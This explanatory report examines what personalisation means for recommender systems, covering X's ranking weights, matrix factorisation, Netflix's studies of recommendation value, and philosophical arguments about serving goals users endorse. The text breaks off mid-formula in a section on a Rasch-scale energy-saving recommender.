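# What genuine personalisation means for recommender systems and how far current systems achieve it

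## How a recommender system decides what each person sees

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a larger collection. Online shops use recommender systems to suggest products, streaming services to suggest films and songs, and social networks to fill users' feeds. *Measuring the Impact of Online Personalisation* (Zanker, Rook and Jannach, 2019), a review of the field, dates research on filtering information for different readers back to the late 1950s. Recommender systems became a research area of their own in the early years of the web, and Amazon, YouTube, Facebook and Netflix came to rely on them.

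The companies that run recommender systems usually call the results personalised. The word can refer to several parts of the process, so understanding how the process works helps in judging how personal it is.

### From thousands of posts to one feed

X (formerly Twitter) is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its main feed, For You. X (2026) describes the design in notes to a May 2026 release. In August the company added the numbers that set how much each kind of behaviour counts (Slashdot, *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*). X builds the feed in three stages common to most large recommender systems: gathering candidates, ranking them and adjusting the result.

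When a person opens the app, the system first gathers a few thousand posts, some from accounts the person follows and others from strangers. It finds the strangers' posts by turning the person and every post into lists of numbers and picking the posts whose numbers best match the person's. It then drops duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts from muted accounts or with muted keywords.

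The system then ranks the remaining posts. For each one, a model estimates how likely this person is to like it, reply to it, repost it, report it, open the author's profile, mute the author and so on. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, one developer's reading of the August code, counts about sixty such predictions per post. A formula combines these predictions into a single ranking score.

X then adjusts the scores and the resulting order. The first post by a given author keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%, so that one busy account cannot fill the screen. Posts from accounts the person does not follow lose a quarter of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the person follows. The system can lift one post by a little-known author to around fifteenth place, and it spreads out posts that resemble each other. It keeps the top fifty,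 checks them for problems such as spam and violence, and shows 35. Similarly, TikTok (2023) explains that its feed generally won't show two videos in a row by the same creator or with the same sound.

The published code is good evidence of how X designed the feed, but weaker evidence of what any one person saw on a given day, because outsiders still cannot confirm that X's servers run exactly what the company has posted. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called an earlier release "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). The August release added much of what was missing, including the weights.

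### Predicting one person's taste from other people's behaviour

Prediction is the part of a recommender system that most resembles knowing someone. The classic method is collaborative filtering, which predicts a person's choices from those of people with similar histories. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) illustrates it with a user named Joe who likes three films. The system finds other users who liked the same three and checks what else they liked. All of them liked *Saving Private Ryan*, so the system recommends that to Joe first. Two of them liked *Dune*, so that comes next. Collaborative filtering doesn't require anyone to describe the films, unlike content filtering, the main alternative. For the radio service Pandora, for example, trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics.

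Matrix factorisation is a more compact form of collaborative filtering, and it did very well in the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings. Picture a table with a row for every user, a column for every film, and a rating wherever a user has rated a film. Almost all the cells are empty, and the task is to fill them in. The method gives each user u a vector (a list of numbers) xᵤ and each film i a vector yᵢ of the same length, perhaps 20 to 100 numbers, and predicts:

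predicted rating = xᵤ · yᵢ

The dot means that the system multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results.

Suppose each film has only two numbers, one for how escapist it is (negative if it is serious) and one for how quirky it is (negative if it is mainstream). A viewer at (0.9, 0.2) likes escapism a lot and quirkiness a little. A mainstream adventure at (0.8, −0.5) gets 0.72 − 0.10 = 0.62, which means 0.62 stars above that film's average. A serious, quirky drama at (−0.7, 0.6) gets −0.63 + 0.12 = −0.51, so the system recommends the adventure.

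No one enters these numbers by hand. The computer starts with arbitrary vectors, predicts a rating that it already has on file, measures the error, and nudges both vectors in the direction that shrinks it. It repeats this over all the known ratings r, looking for the vectors that minimise

Σ [ (rᵤᵢ − xᵤ · yᵢ)² + λ(|xᵤ|² + |yᵢ|²) ]

where the term with λ penalises large numbers, so that the vectors don't simply memorise accidents in the data. People can sometimes name the factors afterwards. In Netflix's data, Koren and colleagues found that the strongest one ran from lowbrow comedies and horror at one end to serious films with strong female leads at the other.

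A lot of the variation in ratings has nothing to do with the match between a person and a film. Almost everybody rates some films highly, and some people are harsh about everything. Koren and colleagues handle this with separate terms. If the average rating is 3.7 stars, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than average, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, then the first estimate for Joe and *Titanic* is 3.9. Joe's taste plays no part in that figure. The full prediction adds the vector product on top:

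predicted rating = average + film's offset + user's offset + xᵤ · yᵢ

When the system ranks films for Joe, the average and his own offset don't affect the order, because they are the same for every film. The order depends on how much people in general like each film and how well it matches Joe's vector. Only the match can make Joe's order different from anyone else's. If the system has no data about him and his vector is all zeros, he gets the films in order of general appeal.

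Engineers call this lack of information about new users the cold-start problem. TikTok deals with it by inviting new users to pick categories such as pets or travel. Those who skip this step start with a generalised feed of popular videos.

A single vector also captures little about the order in which things happened. Koren and colleagues let the vectors change over time, so that a fan of psychological thrillers could become a fan of crime dramas a year later. Newer systems, including those built by Netflix and X, take the user's history as input, as a sequence. X uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, which it adapted from the language model Grok-1. The model takes a list of what the user recently liked, replied to and shared, together with the candidate posts, and estimates the probability of each action on each candidate. X's engineers say they have removed "every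 single hand-engineered feature", meaning the clues to relevance that programmers used to choose.

A sequence model of this kind applies the same learned parameters to every user and takes each person's own history as input. X also keeps a learned vector for each user, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* points out, so recent clicks are not the only thing that distinguishes users. When X searches for posts by strangers, it still multiplies a user vector by a post vector, much as the film-rating systems did in 2009.

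All of these methods need evidence of what people like. An explicit signal is something a user deliberately tells the system, such as a star rating or a tap on "Not Interested". An implicit signal is behaviour from which the system infers interest, such as a purchase, a search or the time someone spends on a video. Explicit signals are scarce. *Interacting with Recommenders* (Jugovac and Jannach, 2017) reports that a substantial fraction of users won't rate items at all, and that in many practical applications users can only look at the recommended items. It also reports that behaviour often matters more than ratings in practical applications. Ratings are also an imperfect measure of taste. One experiment reviewed in the paper suggests that people respond differently to a scale from 0 to 10 than to one from −5 to 5, even though both have eleven steps.

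Implicit signals are plentiful but harder to interpret, because people do things for reasons unrelated to what they like. Koren and colleagues suggest giving each observation a confidence level, so that a show someone watches repeatedly counts for more than one they watched once. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, Meta's public explanation of its suggested posts, shows how detailed these records have become. The signals include which posts a user has shared in the past 180 days, how many seconds they viewed each post, by topic, and whose posts they have taken screenshots of.

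### The ranking score

Once a system has predicted a range of actions, it has to decide how much each one matters. The usual method is a weighted sum:

s(u,i) = Σₖ wₖ pₖ(u,i)

Here s(u,i) is the ranking score of item i for user u, pₖ(u,i) is the predicted chance that u takes action k on i, and wₖ is the weight on that action. The weights are often called objective weights because together they define what the system optimises for.

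Suppose a feed counts only two actions: finishing a post, with a weight of 1, and commenting on it, with a weight of 10. The model predicts that a user named Ana has a 0.60 chance of finishing post A and a 0.01 chance of commenting on it. For post B, the chances are 0.40 and 0.05.

Post A: 1 × 0.60 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.70

Post B: 1 × 0.40 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.90

B goes first, even though Ana is more likely to finish A and will probably comment on neither. If Ana gives comments no weight, perhaps because most of her comments are arguments she later regrets, A goes first, with a score of 0.60 to B's 0.40. The order flips when the weight on comments passes 5, because B's extra 0.04 chance of a comment then outweighs its 0.20 lower chance of being finished. The predictions are the same in each case, and even perfectly accurate predictions would not determine whether the company should set the weight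 above or below 5.

X's weights show what such choices look like in practice. In the August code a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow about 4, a reply 5 and copying the post's link 20. Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, presented these as points per action, with a copied link worth 40 likes. That skips a step, because the weights multiply predicted chances and not actions that have already happened. The same mistake produced a popular claim that one report cancels out 468 likes, from dividing the weight of −234 on reports by the 0.5 on likes. What the formula does is narrower. If a particular reader has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reporting a post, the post loses 0.234 in that reader's ranking, and a 47% chance of a like from the same reader would make up for it. Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect.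 (Actual reports may still affect a post by other routes, such as moderation.)

In the Ana example, a company can make four things individual or keep them the same for everyone. The first is the data, here the record of what Ana has watched and commented on. The second is the predictions, the 0.60 and 0.01 that the model calculates for her, which would be different for someone else. The third is the objective weights, 1 and 10, which could be hers or everybody's. The fourth is the power to change any of these, by deleting part of the record, correcting a prediction, or setting the weight on comments to zero.

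On X, the data and the predictions are individual, but the weights are constants in a configuration file, with one exception. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported that in July 2026 X began to favour posts from mutuals, people who follow each other. The August code does this by raising the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts by a mutual. If Ana has a 2% chance of replying to such a post, the reply term rises from 0.10 to 0.40. This is less personal than it looks, because Ana's mutuals are part of her data, while the rule that quadruples the reply weight is the same for everyone. Ana did not choose that rule.

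X can also change the weights at any time. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a running commentary on the releases, a user called Mick reports that by December the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight on "not interested" had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted after an earlier release in 2023 that platforms tend to adjust their weights frequently. Such changes can reorder people's feeds when nothing about the people has changed. X's vice-president of product, Keith Coleman, has said that engineers will consider code changes that outsiders propose. That would give the public some influence over the formula, but Ana would still share it with other users.

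Users have some control over the rest of the process. They can block accounts and mute words on X. On Facebook, tapping "Show more" or "Show less" temporarily raises or lowers the ranking score of a post and others like it. How much these controls achieve is a separate question. The rest of this report covers which of four things a given system makes individual: the data, the predictions, the objective weights or the power to change them.

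### How researchers and platforms use the word

Zanker and colleagues define online personalisation as a process in which a system makes assumptions about a person's goals, interests and preferences, and tailors content and interaction to them to provide the most relevant experience. This definition is broad and lists goals first, but the research they review is narrower and varies by field.

In machine learning, researchers typically take a log of past ratings or clicks, hide part of it, and see how well an algorithm predicts the hidden part. They assume that more accurate predictions give people a better experience. Zanker and colleagues cite considerable evidence that greater accuracy often doesn't improve the experience, or that users don't notice the difference. One reason is that an accurate list may be full of things people already know about. Researchers in human-computer interaction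 have looked instead at whether personalisation saves people effort and leaves them more satisfied. Businesses have ultimately wanted customers to spend more and stay.

A user's feeling that a feed or other content is personal is a poor guide to whether it is. In one experiment in the review, by Tam and Ho, participants perceived content as personalised when it merely addressed them by name, although they remembered it later only if it was relevant to what they were doing. Li found that whether people saw a message as personalised depended on how well it matched their expectations, and not necessarily on whether anyone had tailored it.

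Platforms use the word "personalisation" mainly for the data and the predictions. TikTok writes that "each person's feed is unique and tailored to that specific individual". This can be true of a system with a single set of weights, because the same model will predict different videos for people with different histories. TikTok also says that it weights factors by their value to the user, so finishing a longer video counts as a strong sign of interest and being in the same country as the creator counts as a weak one. But TikTok's staff reassess those weights. The company advises users who want to shape their feed to "simply use and enjoy the app", which amounts to supplying more data.

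Meta describes the Facebook feed as "personalized based on your activity" and says the system gives a higher rank to content it predicts will be more valuable to the user. Almost all the predictions it lists are about behaviour, such as how long someone will look at a post and whether they will like it, share it or join a group. The one closest to predicting an opinion is whether the user will tap "Show more" when that option appears. Meta tells users who want content that is not personalised to go to the Feeds tab and use the search box, where the results depend on the term they enter. In Meta's usage, then, a list is personalised when it is inferred from what Ana did last month, but not when it answers what she has just asked for.

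## The view that personalisation means predicting each person's choices

Many people who build recommender systems consider a system personal when it predicts each user's choices better than any rule applied to everyone. The usual rule for comparison is popularity, which recommends the same well-known titles to every user. In *The Netflix Recommender System*, Gomez-Uribe and Hunt (2015) described this approach from inside the company. They wrote that a typical Netflix member loses interest after 60 to 90 seconds of choosing, having looked at 10 to 20 titles on one or two screens, so the system has to show something the member will want to watch before then. They found that the take-rate, the share of recommendations that lead to a play, was substantially higher when Netflix ranked titles for each member instead of by popularity.

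A rule that ranks titles the same way for everyone can get the order wrong for a particular user. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) divides a title's value to a user into its general appeal and its personal fit, much as the film-rating formula does. Suppose a hit has a general appeal of 3 and a lesser-known drama has 2. A popularity ranking puts the hit first for everyone. If personal fit adds 2 to the drama's value for Ana and nothing to the hit's, the drama is worth 4 to her and the hit 3. Only a system that can estimate personal fit will put the drama first for her.

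Personal recommendations help more when people's tastes differ more. *Impact of Rankings and Personalized Recommendations in Marketplaces* (2025) presents a theoretical model in which their advantage over a single public ranking grows in proportion to how much individual fit matters. When supply is limited, a public ranking can't raise average welfare in this model, but even imperfect personal recommendations can.

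By this standard, a system can be good without being highly individual. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt report that Netflix's main ranking algorithm worked better when it mixed personal signals with a good deal of popularity. In another test, Netflix compared two lists of titles similar to *House of Cards*. The list that leaned more on popular titles did better, even though the other looked more relevant and included the original version of the series. If most people will choose a hit, someone who holds the prediction view has no reason to object to a system that shows it to most people.

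### Why behaviour counts for more than ratings

In 2017 Netflix replaced its five-star ratings with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Todd Yellin, then the company's vice-president of product, explained the change with an example (Tubefilter, 2017). A person might give five stars to a documentary about unrest in Ukraine and three to the latest Adam Sandler film, yet watch the Sandler film ten times more often. "What you do versus what you say you like are different things," he said. On the prediction view, the Sandler film is the better recommendation, because the system's job is to find what the person will watch.

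Gomez-Uribe and Hunt also give a practical reason. When Netflix sent out DVDs by post, a star rating was the main sign that a member had watched a film. Streaming produces far more evidence, including the time of day, the device, and which recommendations a member saw and passed over. They also think people are poor judges of what will help them. Customers ask for as much choice as possible and comprehensive search tools, but a few compelling choices, simply presented, work better. One of them compared the top nine titles that two versions of the algorithm had picked for him and couldn't tell which version was better.

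Behaviour can also mislead. *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out that a click may be an accident, a purchase may be a gift, and someone who ignored an item may never have seen it. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) adds that people now change their behaviour to steer their feeds, so a click can be closer to a request than to a natural reaction. Engineers deal with some of this by discarding weak evidence. For example, *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a new Netflix ranking model that leaves out very short plays and keeps fuller records of long plays and thumbs-up ratings.

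Netflix still uses thumbs-up ratings to ask people what they like. Netflix's *Goodbye Stars, Hello Thumbs* reports that replacing stars with thumbs increased ratings activity by 200% in the company's tests. People who hold the prediction view can treat these ratings as further evidence about what to recommend, without settling the separate dispute over whether people want what they watch.

### Testing predictions on past and live behaviour

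Companies, like academic researchers, first test a system on past behaviour that they have hidden from it. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt describe how this might work with 100 variants of a ranking algorithm. Engineers train each variant on data up to two days ago and use it to rank the catalogue for a sample of members. The engineers then check where each variant ranked the titles those members played in the last two days.

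A common score is the reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the title's position. If Ana played one film, which variant A had placed fourth and variant B had placed second, A scores 1/4 and B scores 1/2. Each variant's mean reciprocal rank is its average score over all the members in the sample.

The best variants go on to an A/B test, a live experiment in which the company randomly assigns members to different versions. *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025) describes the whole process as a funnel, because cheap tests on old data leave only a few candidates for the slow, expensive live stage. Netflix's live tests typically ran for two to six months. The company checked whether people used the changed feature more, watched more overall, and kept their subscriptions. Retention was the main target, but changes in it are hard to detect. If half the members in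 a test keep subscribing, Netflix needs about two million people per version to detect a difference of 0.1 percentage points.

Gomez-Uribe and Hunt acknowledge that tests on old data depend on the assumption that people would have played the same titles whatever the system had recommended. An algorithm that makes very different recommendations is therefore likely to score badly, because members had little chance to play titles that the old algorithm never showed them. Netflix relied on these tests "for lack of a better option", but they predicted the results of live tests less well than Gomez-Uribe and Hunt wanted.

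In a recent example, GenRec's mean reciprocal rank on past data was about 1.6% higher than that of Netflix's existing ranker. In a four-week live test on about 10% of Netflix's traffic, the company's core metric rose by 0.006%. A clear gain in predicting plays can therefore go with a very small change in the outcome a company cares about. The two figures measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that most of the improvement disappeared. GenRec was compared with a ranker that Netflix had refined for years, so we can infer little from the result about the total value of personalisation.

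### What personal recommendations add at Netflix

*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) estimates how much less people would watch if Netflix replaced its recommender with something simpler. The study uses 35 days of viewing records from early 2025, covering about two million active US users and a catalogue of about 7,000 titles.

The difficulty is that Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway. If Ana watches a thriller from her homepage, she might have searched for it had it not been there. The authors separate the two influences with a model in which each user, each day, either picks one title or watches nothing. The pull of title j on user i on day t is

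vᵢⱼₜ = Aᵢₜ · Bⱼ + βⱼ

Here Aᵢₜ stands for the user's tastes on that day and Bⱼ for the title's characteristics. Both are lists of numbers, as in matrix factorisation. The last term, βⱼ, is a bonus that counts only if the title is among the recommendations on the user's homepage. Its size depends on the title and its place on the page, but it is the same for every user. The chance that the user watches the title is then

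exp(vᵢⱼₜ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(vᵢₖₜ))

where the sum covers every title and the 1 stands for the option of watching nothing.

Suppose a catalogue has only one title, and Ana (v = −2) is more inclined to watch it than another user, Ben (v = −4). Without a recommendation, the formula gives Ana a 12% chance of watching and Ben a 2% chance. A bonus of 1 raises these to 27% and 5%. The increase is 15 percentage points for Ana and only 3 for Ben, because Ana was already more likely to watch.

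To estimate the real bonuses, the researchers needed cases in which Netflix had recommended a title for reasons unrelated to the user's taste. Such cases exist because Netflix's system randomly varies some of what it shows to learn from the results. The researchers compared people with similar histories who did and didn't happen to see a given title among their recommendations.

They then checked the model against a separate five-week randomised experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. In each group, Netflix showed titles from one category, such as unscripted shows, more often and a random set of other titles less often. The researchers measured where the lost viewing went. If people watch the demoted titles 100 fewer times and a certain film 20 more times, that film's diversion ratio is 20%. The model, fitted only to users whose recommendations Netflix had not changed,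 predicted these ratios well, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and measured ratios. The predictions accounted for 73% of the variation.

The experiment is good evidence that the model captures how people switch between titles when some become more prominent. But the experiment made changes only about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests. Replacing the entire recommender would be a much bigger change, and its effects could only be simulated.

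| Recommendations in the simulation | Change in engagement | Change in concentration of viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| Most popular titles, the same for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation | −4% | +37.5% |

Engagement here is the chance that a user watches anything on a given day. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each title's share of viewing, so it rises when a few titles take most of the viewing. If two titles each have half the viewing, the index is 0.5. If one has 90% and the other 10%, it is 0.82.

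Popularity ranking orders titles the same way for everyone, so the 12% fall in engagement is the most direct support for the prediction view. If engagement under the current system is 100, it is 88 with popularity ranking and 96 with matrix factorisation. A basic version of the 2009 method therefore closes two-thirds of the gap, and Netflix's later additions close the rest.

The simulation used an untuned textbook version of matrix factorisation that Netflix never used, and a better-tuned one would probably have lost less than 4%. But the simulation also assumes that people would trust the recommendations as much as before even after they got worse, so the authors think the losses are probably underestimates.

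Aridor and colleagues write that recommendations drive about 80% of viewing on Netflix, but most of this viewing would probably continue without personalisation. In the simulation, 84% of engagement remains even when the homepage shows random titles. People can still search for something, go back to a series they haven't finished, or pick one of the random titles.

### Selection, targeting and exposure

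When Netflix recommends a title to someone, that person is much more likely to watch it than an average user who gets no such recommendation. Zielnicki and colleagues divide this gap into three parts. In the example above, suppose Ana is the person Netflix picks and Ben is the average user. Ana has a 27% chance of watching with the recommendation and Ben has a 2% chance without it, so the gap is 25 percentage points.

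Ten of those points are selection, because Ana had a 12% chance of watching without a recommendation and Ben had a 2% chance. Three points are exposure, what a recommendation adds for an average user like Ben. The remaining 12 are targeting, the extra effect of recommending the title to Ana instead of Ben, since it raises her chance of watching by 15 points and his by 3.

At Netflix, selection accounted for 51.3% of the gap, targeting for 41.9% and exposure for 6.8%. Exposure's share is small even though a recommendation roughly triples an average user's chance of watching a title, because that chance is tiny without one. With matrix factorisation the three parts were much closer in size, and with random recommendations exposure dominated. Netflix's current system is much better than either at finding people who will respond to a recommendation.

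Selection shows that the system picks the right people, but the recommendation doesn't cause this part of the gap. The viewing that the recommendation adds comes from targeting and exposure, which together make up slightly less than half of the gap.

The targeting figure also depends on the assumption that the bonus is the same for every user. The model therefore attributes Ana's stronger response entirely to her tastes and the other titles on offer. Some people may be more suggestible than others, but the model has no term for that, and the authors warn readers to treat the simulations as approximate for this reason. A company could raise engagement by finding titles that suit people or by finding people who are easy to persuade, and these results can't separate the two.

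### Why moderately popular titles gain most

Targeting helps moderately popular titles most. Hits such as *Stranger Things* need little extra promotion, as Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* (2026) explains, and obscure titles appeal only to very specific audiences. The titles in between have large audiences who may not find them on their own.

Aridor and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which the system recommends a hit whenever it can't predict what a user would like best. A better algorithm identifies more of the users who would prefer something else. A title's gain depends on how many users like it best and how much better the system gets at identifying them. For example, if a mid-popularity drama is the best choice for 35% of users, and an upgrade raises the share of them that the system identifies from 50% to 60%, the system correctly recommends the drama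 to another 3.5% of all users. If an obscure film is the best choice for 5% of users, and the share identified rises from 10% to 30%, the film gains only 1% of all users. Hits gain little because the system already recommends them to nearly everyone who would like them best.

The same researchers tested this in a live experiment on 8.5 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements moved viewing from the top 5% of titles to those between the top 5% and the bottom half, while viewing of the bottom half hardly changed. Hours watched rose by 0.37% and the number of different titles people played by 1.2%. Roughly two months of updates raised the number of days with at least one play by 0.21%, about a twentieth of the size of the loss in the matrix factorisation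 simulation.

It is less clear whether people watched things that suited them better. They gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings and watched 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, but both figures fell slightly as a share of everything they played. The paper suggests that better recommendations led people to try titles they would otherwise have skipped, and that these were weaker matches. An attempt to allow for the extra plays didn't establish whether the titles people switched to were better or worse than the ones they would have watched before.

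### One model for two million histories

The model in Zielnicki and colleagues' study and X's ranking model each apply one set of learned parameters to every user's history. X also keeps learned vectors for individual users, but the study's model does not.

The model looks up the vectors of the titles the user has watched, in order. A small neural network transforms these vectors and assigns each one a weight. The model adds the weighted vectors and passes the total through a second network, which produces Aᵢₜ, the user's current preference state.

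Suppose each title has one number for reality television and one for thrillers, and we leave out the two transformations. Ana has watched a dating show at (1, 0), another at (0.8, 0.2) and a thriller at (0, 1), with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 respectively. Her preference state is (0.74, 0.26), which leans towards reality television. If she watches two more thrillers this week, her preference state will change without anyone retraining the model.

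This design keeps the model manageable because its size depends on the number of titles and the complexity of the networks, not on the number of users. It also improves predictions about Ana by learning from many other people. When fitted to data from only 1% of the users, the model explained nearly 60% less of the variation in the experiment's diversion ratios.

Zielnicki and colleagues built their model to study viewers, and it isn't Netflix's live recommender. But Netflix's engineers have been moving in the same direction. At a 2025 conference, Yesu Feng of Netflix described one large shared model that learns from interaction histories and supports recommendations across the service, according to a summary by the organiser, AI Engineer. GenRec converts the history and details such as the user's country and device into text, which a language model uses to score the whole catalogue at once.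 To save computing time, the engineers condense binge-watching sessions and leave out or summarise older viewing. In one example, they cut the text from about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to about 1,700 with almost no loss of accuracy.

In the study's model, everything individual comes from the data, so two people with identical viewing histories have identical preference states. Some critics conclude that such systems only sort people into groups. On the prediction view, though, the test is whether the shared model predicts Ana's choices better than the alternatives do.

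### From engagement to value

The main evidence for the prediction view comes from Netflix, which has a stake in the answer. Five of the simulation study's six authors worked for Netflix and held a financial interest in it, and the sixth, Guy Aridor, was a paid contractor. The 2026 experiment's authors were all Netflix employees while they worked on it. They disclose this and describe their methods in detail, but the viewing data belong to Netflix, so outsiders can't easily repeat the analysis.

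Both studies also mainly measure how much people watch. Zielnicki and colleagues say that higher retention should reflect greater benefit to consumers, but they decline to claim a precise value for users because different mechanisms could produce the same increase in viewing, with different implications for welfare. For example, a recommendation might save Ana twenty minutes of searching for a film she will love, or it might keep her watching on a night when she had meant to go to bed. The model would represent both as a bonus that makes her more likely to press play.

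Gomez-Uribe and Hunt went further in 2015. They argued that maximising Netflix's revenue was "fairly equivalent" to maximising the value that members get, because the revenue came entirely from monthly subscriptions that members could easily cancel. This is a reasonable argument for a service that people pay for and can leave, but it is much weaker for a free feed funded by advertising, because users never have to decide whether it is worth the money. Even at Netflix, retention is an imprecise measure of value, since a committed subscriber may not cancel when a change makes the service slightly worse. Netflix also tracks engagement because it correlates strongly with retention, but this makes engagement a less direct measure of value than retention itself.

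Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov came closer to measuring value in a field experiment that compared personalised rankings with a bestseller list at the online retailer Wayfair. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) summarises the results as showing that personalisation produced substantial gains for consumers, although some benefited much more than others. Netflix subscribers pay nothing extra for any particular title, so researchers there can't use prices to estimate the value of a better match.

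### The dispute over accuracy

Some researchers who study recommender systems have criticised the prediction view. In 2006 McNee, Riedl and Konstan argued that the most accurate recommendations by the standard measures are sometimes not the most useful. In 2011 Xavier Amatriain objected that the usual formulas, including the squared errors in matrix factorisation, treat all steps between star ratings as equal. Ratings put films in order, but the step from one star to two need not mean the same as the step from four to five.

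*We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (Said, Pera and Ekstrand, 2025) argues that the field has changed its methods since then without fixing the underlying problem. Researchers now mostly rank items instead of predicting star ratings, but they still reward a system for ranking highly what people chose before. Suppose Ana watched a mediocre film on Tuesday because it was on her homepage. A new system that ranks the same film first gets the top score. A system that ranks a much better film first gets no credit for it, because Ana never had the chance to play it. Statistical corrections can adjust for what the old system tended to show people, but they can't correctly evaluate a good recommendation that a user never saw.

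The tests can be unreliable even at measuring what they are meant to measure. Said and colleagues report that the same algorithm can produce significantly different results in different software packages, and that these differences are sometimes larger than the improvements researchers claim. They also cite a review of papers that focus on evaluation, which found that 32% of the papers used a single measure and over 70% used three or fewer. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that the algorithms that do best on old data often don't do best with real users. Even complete and unbiased data might not capture long-term satisfaction.

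Practical constraints explain much of this. *Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) points out that most academics can't run live experiments because they don't have access to a platform. Even researchers who want to go beyond accuracy usually test on existing data. *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025) surveys work on lists that reflect the full mix of a user's interests, so that someone who mostly watches romances and sometimes watches thrillers gets some of each. Of the studies it covers, 88% tested their methods on existing data, 8% ran user studies, and only one ran a live experiment.

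Defenders of the prediction view can reply that better measures can be added, since the view doesn't require a system to predict the next click. A system could instead predict whether someone will still be using the service next year. Netflix trains its GenRec model to rank the titles that people went on to watch or rate highly, but weights the training examples by longer-term measures. An example counts for more if similar viewing in the past was associated with members returning to the service, exploring more of the catalogue or staying engaged over time. Li and colleagues introduced these weights because a model trained only on what people did next might favour binge-watching over discovery.

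This is a good answer to the complaint that accuracy tests are too short-sighted, but Netflix still decides what counts as success. It chooses the rewards, and some of them serve business aims, such as balancing films against games and live events. The measures of long-term satisfaction also come from behaviour, so they record that Ana came back but not whether she was glad she did. For this reason, Said and colleagues doubt that new metrics will be enough. They want researchers to state which human goals a system is meant to serve and to involve users in designing and evaluating it.

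## The view that personalisation means serving goals a person endorses

Some philosophers, and some researchers who build recommender systems, think a system is personal when it serves goals the person endorses, meaning wants that, on reflection, the person approves of having. They don't think predicting people's choices is enough. This standard agrees with the prediction view whenever people do what they would like to be doing. But if Ana watches comedy clips in bed until one in the morning and wishes she didn't, a feed that keeps finding clips she will watch does well on the prediction view and badly on this one.

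### Wanting something and wanting to want it

*Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account of this kind of conflict to social media feeds. Frankfurt distinguishes first-order desires for things, such as Ana's desire for another clip, from second-order desires about one's own desires, such as her wish that she didn't want the clip. His best-known example is an addict who hates the addiction but takes the drug anyway, a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". On his account, people are true to themselves when they act on desires they want to act on.

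Gerald Dworkin developed a similar account, with more weight on a person's capacity to reflect on their desires and accept or change them. *Recommender Systems, Autonomy and User Engagement* (2023) draws on both philosophers and warns that recommender systems may bypass this reflection. If each clip starts as soon as the last one ends, Ana may never consider whether she wants to be someone who watches them. A feed can therefore fail her by ignoring a second-order desire she already has, or by giving her no chance to form one.

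Suppose Ben has watched the same clips as Ana at the same hours. He works late shifts and looks forward to the clips each day. A system that learns only from viewing can't tell the two apart. It serves both of Ben's desires, because he wants the clips and is happy to want them, but only one of Ana's.

To illustrate the problem, Brown describes someone who stops scrolling and spends twelve seconds on a video. The watch time is the same whether the person enjoyed the video and wants more, found it eye-catching but thinks such videos are a waste of time, or watched it because they hated it.

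Brown concludes that current systems work against second-order desires "by design", because they rely on signals that can't reveal them. The argument is convincing for clicks and watch time, but other behaviour can reveal second-order desires. Brown also cites an experiment in which Allcott, Gentzkow and Song let people set hard-to-override screen-time limits on their phones. Nobody paid them to use the limits, yet 78% set them and kept using them into the final weeks. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day. If Ana set a limit at midnight and Ben didn't, a system that used this information could tell them apart.

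### Listening to what users say

In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argued that designers should listen to what users say as well as watch what they do. One of their examples came from a talk by Neil Hunt, co-author of the 2015 Netflix paper. Hunt pointed out that Netflix's key measure, whether people watch films, can't distinguish between a member who gets value from the service and one who is addicted to it.

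Their main argument concerns people who say one thing and do another. Such people may not understand their own desires, in which case a system should follow their behaviour rather than what they say. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour, in which case a system that follows it will reinforce something they want to change. Todd Yellin's viewer, who gave five stars to a documentary but kept watching Adam Sandler, could be in either position. Netflix assumed that behaviour was the better guide, but a designer can't tell from the viewing record whether that was right and has to ask the viewer.

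Ekstrand and Willemsen accept that implicit signals work better in most existing applications. They focus on the exceptions, where a person is trying to move away from their past behaviour, such as by eating more healthily, using less energy, developing new musical tastes, or reading fewer posts that make them angry.

One system they describe, by Starke, Willemsen and Snijders, recommends ways to save energy. It uses a Rasch scale, which puts the difficulty of each action, d, and the person's ability, a, on the same scale. The chance that the person takes the action is

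exp(a − d) / (1 + exp(a − d))

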